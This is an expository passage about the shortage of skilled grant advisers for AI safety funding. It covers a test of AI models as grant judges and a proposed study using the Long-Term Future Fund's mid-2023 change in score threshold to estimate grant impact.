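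More money will worsen the shortage of people who can judge grants well. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of that money depends on a tiny number of advisers. As of August 2026, AI could not simply replace these advisers. The best model Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time and tended to overvalue proposals that answered the question they had been written for.

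Agreement is a poor substitute for results, which researchers could study using the change in the Long-Term Future Fund's threshold. An application with an average score of 2.7 would have succeeded in June 2023 and failed in August, for reasons unrelated to its quality. Researchers could find out what applicants with scores near 2.7 from before and after the change did over the next three years, and ask judges who did not know which applicants were funded to rate the work. If the funded applicants had done no better, the grants closest to the threshold probably made little difference. The groups would be small, however, and managers may have become stricter or more lenient between the two dates. To learn whether scores predict success, the fund would also have to score its strongest applications carefully, including those it is already certain to approve.
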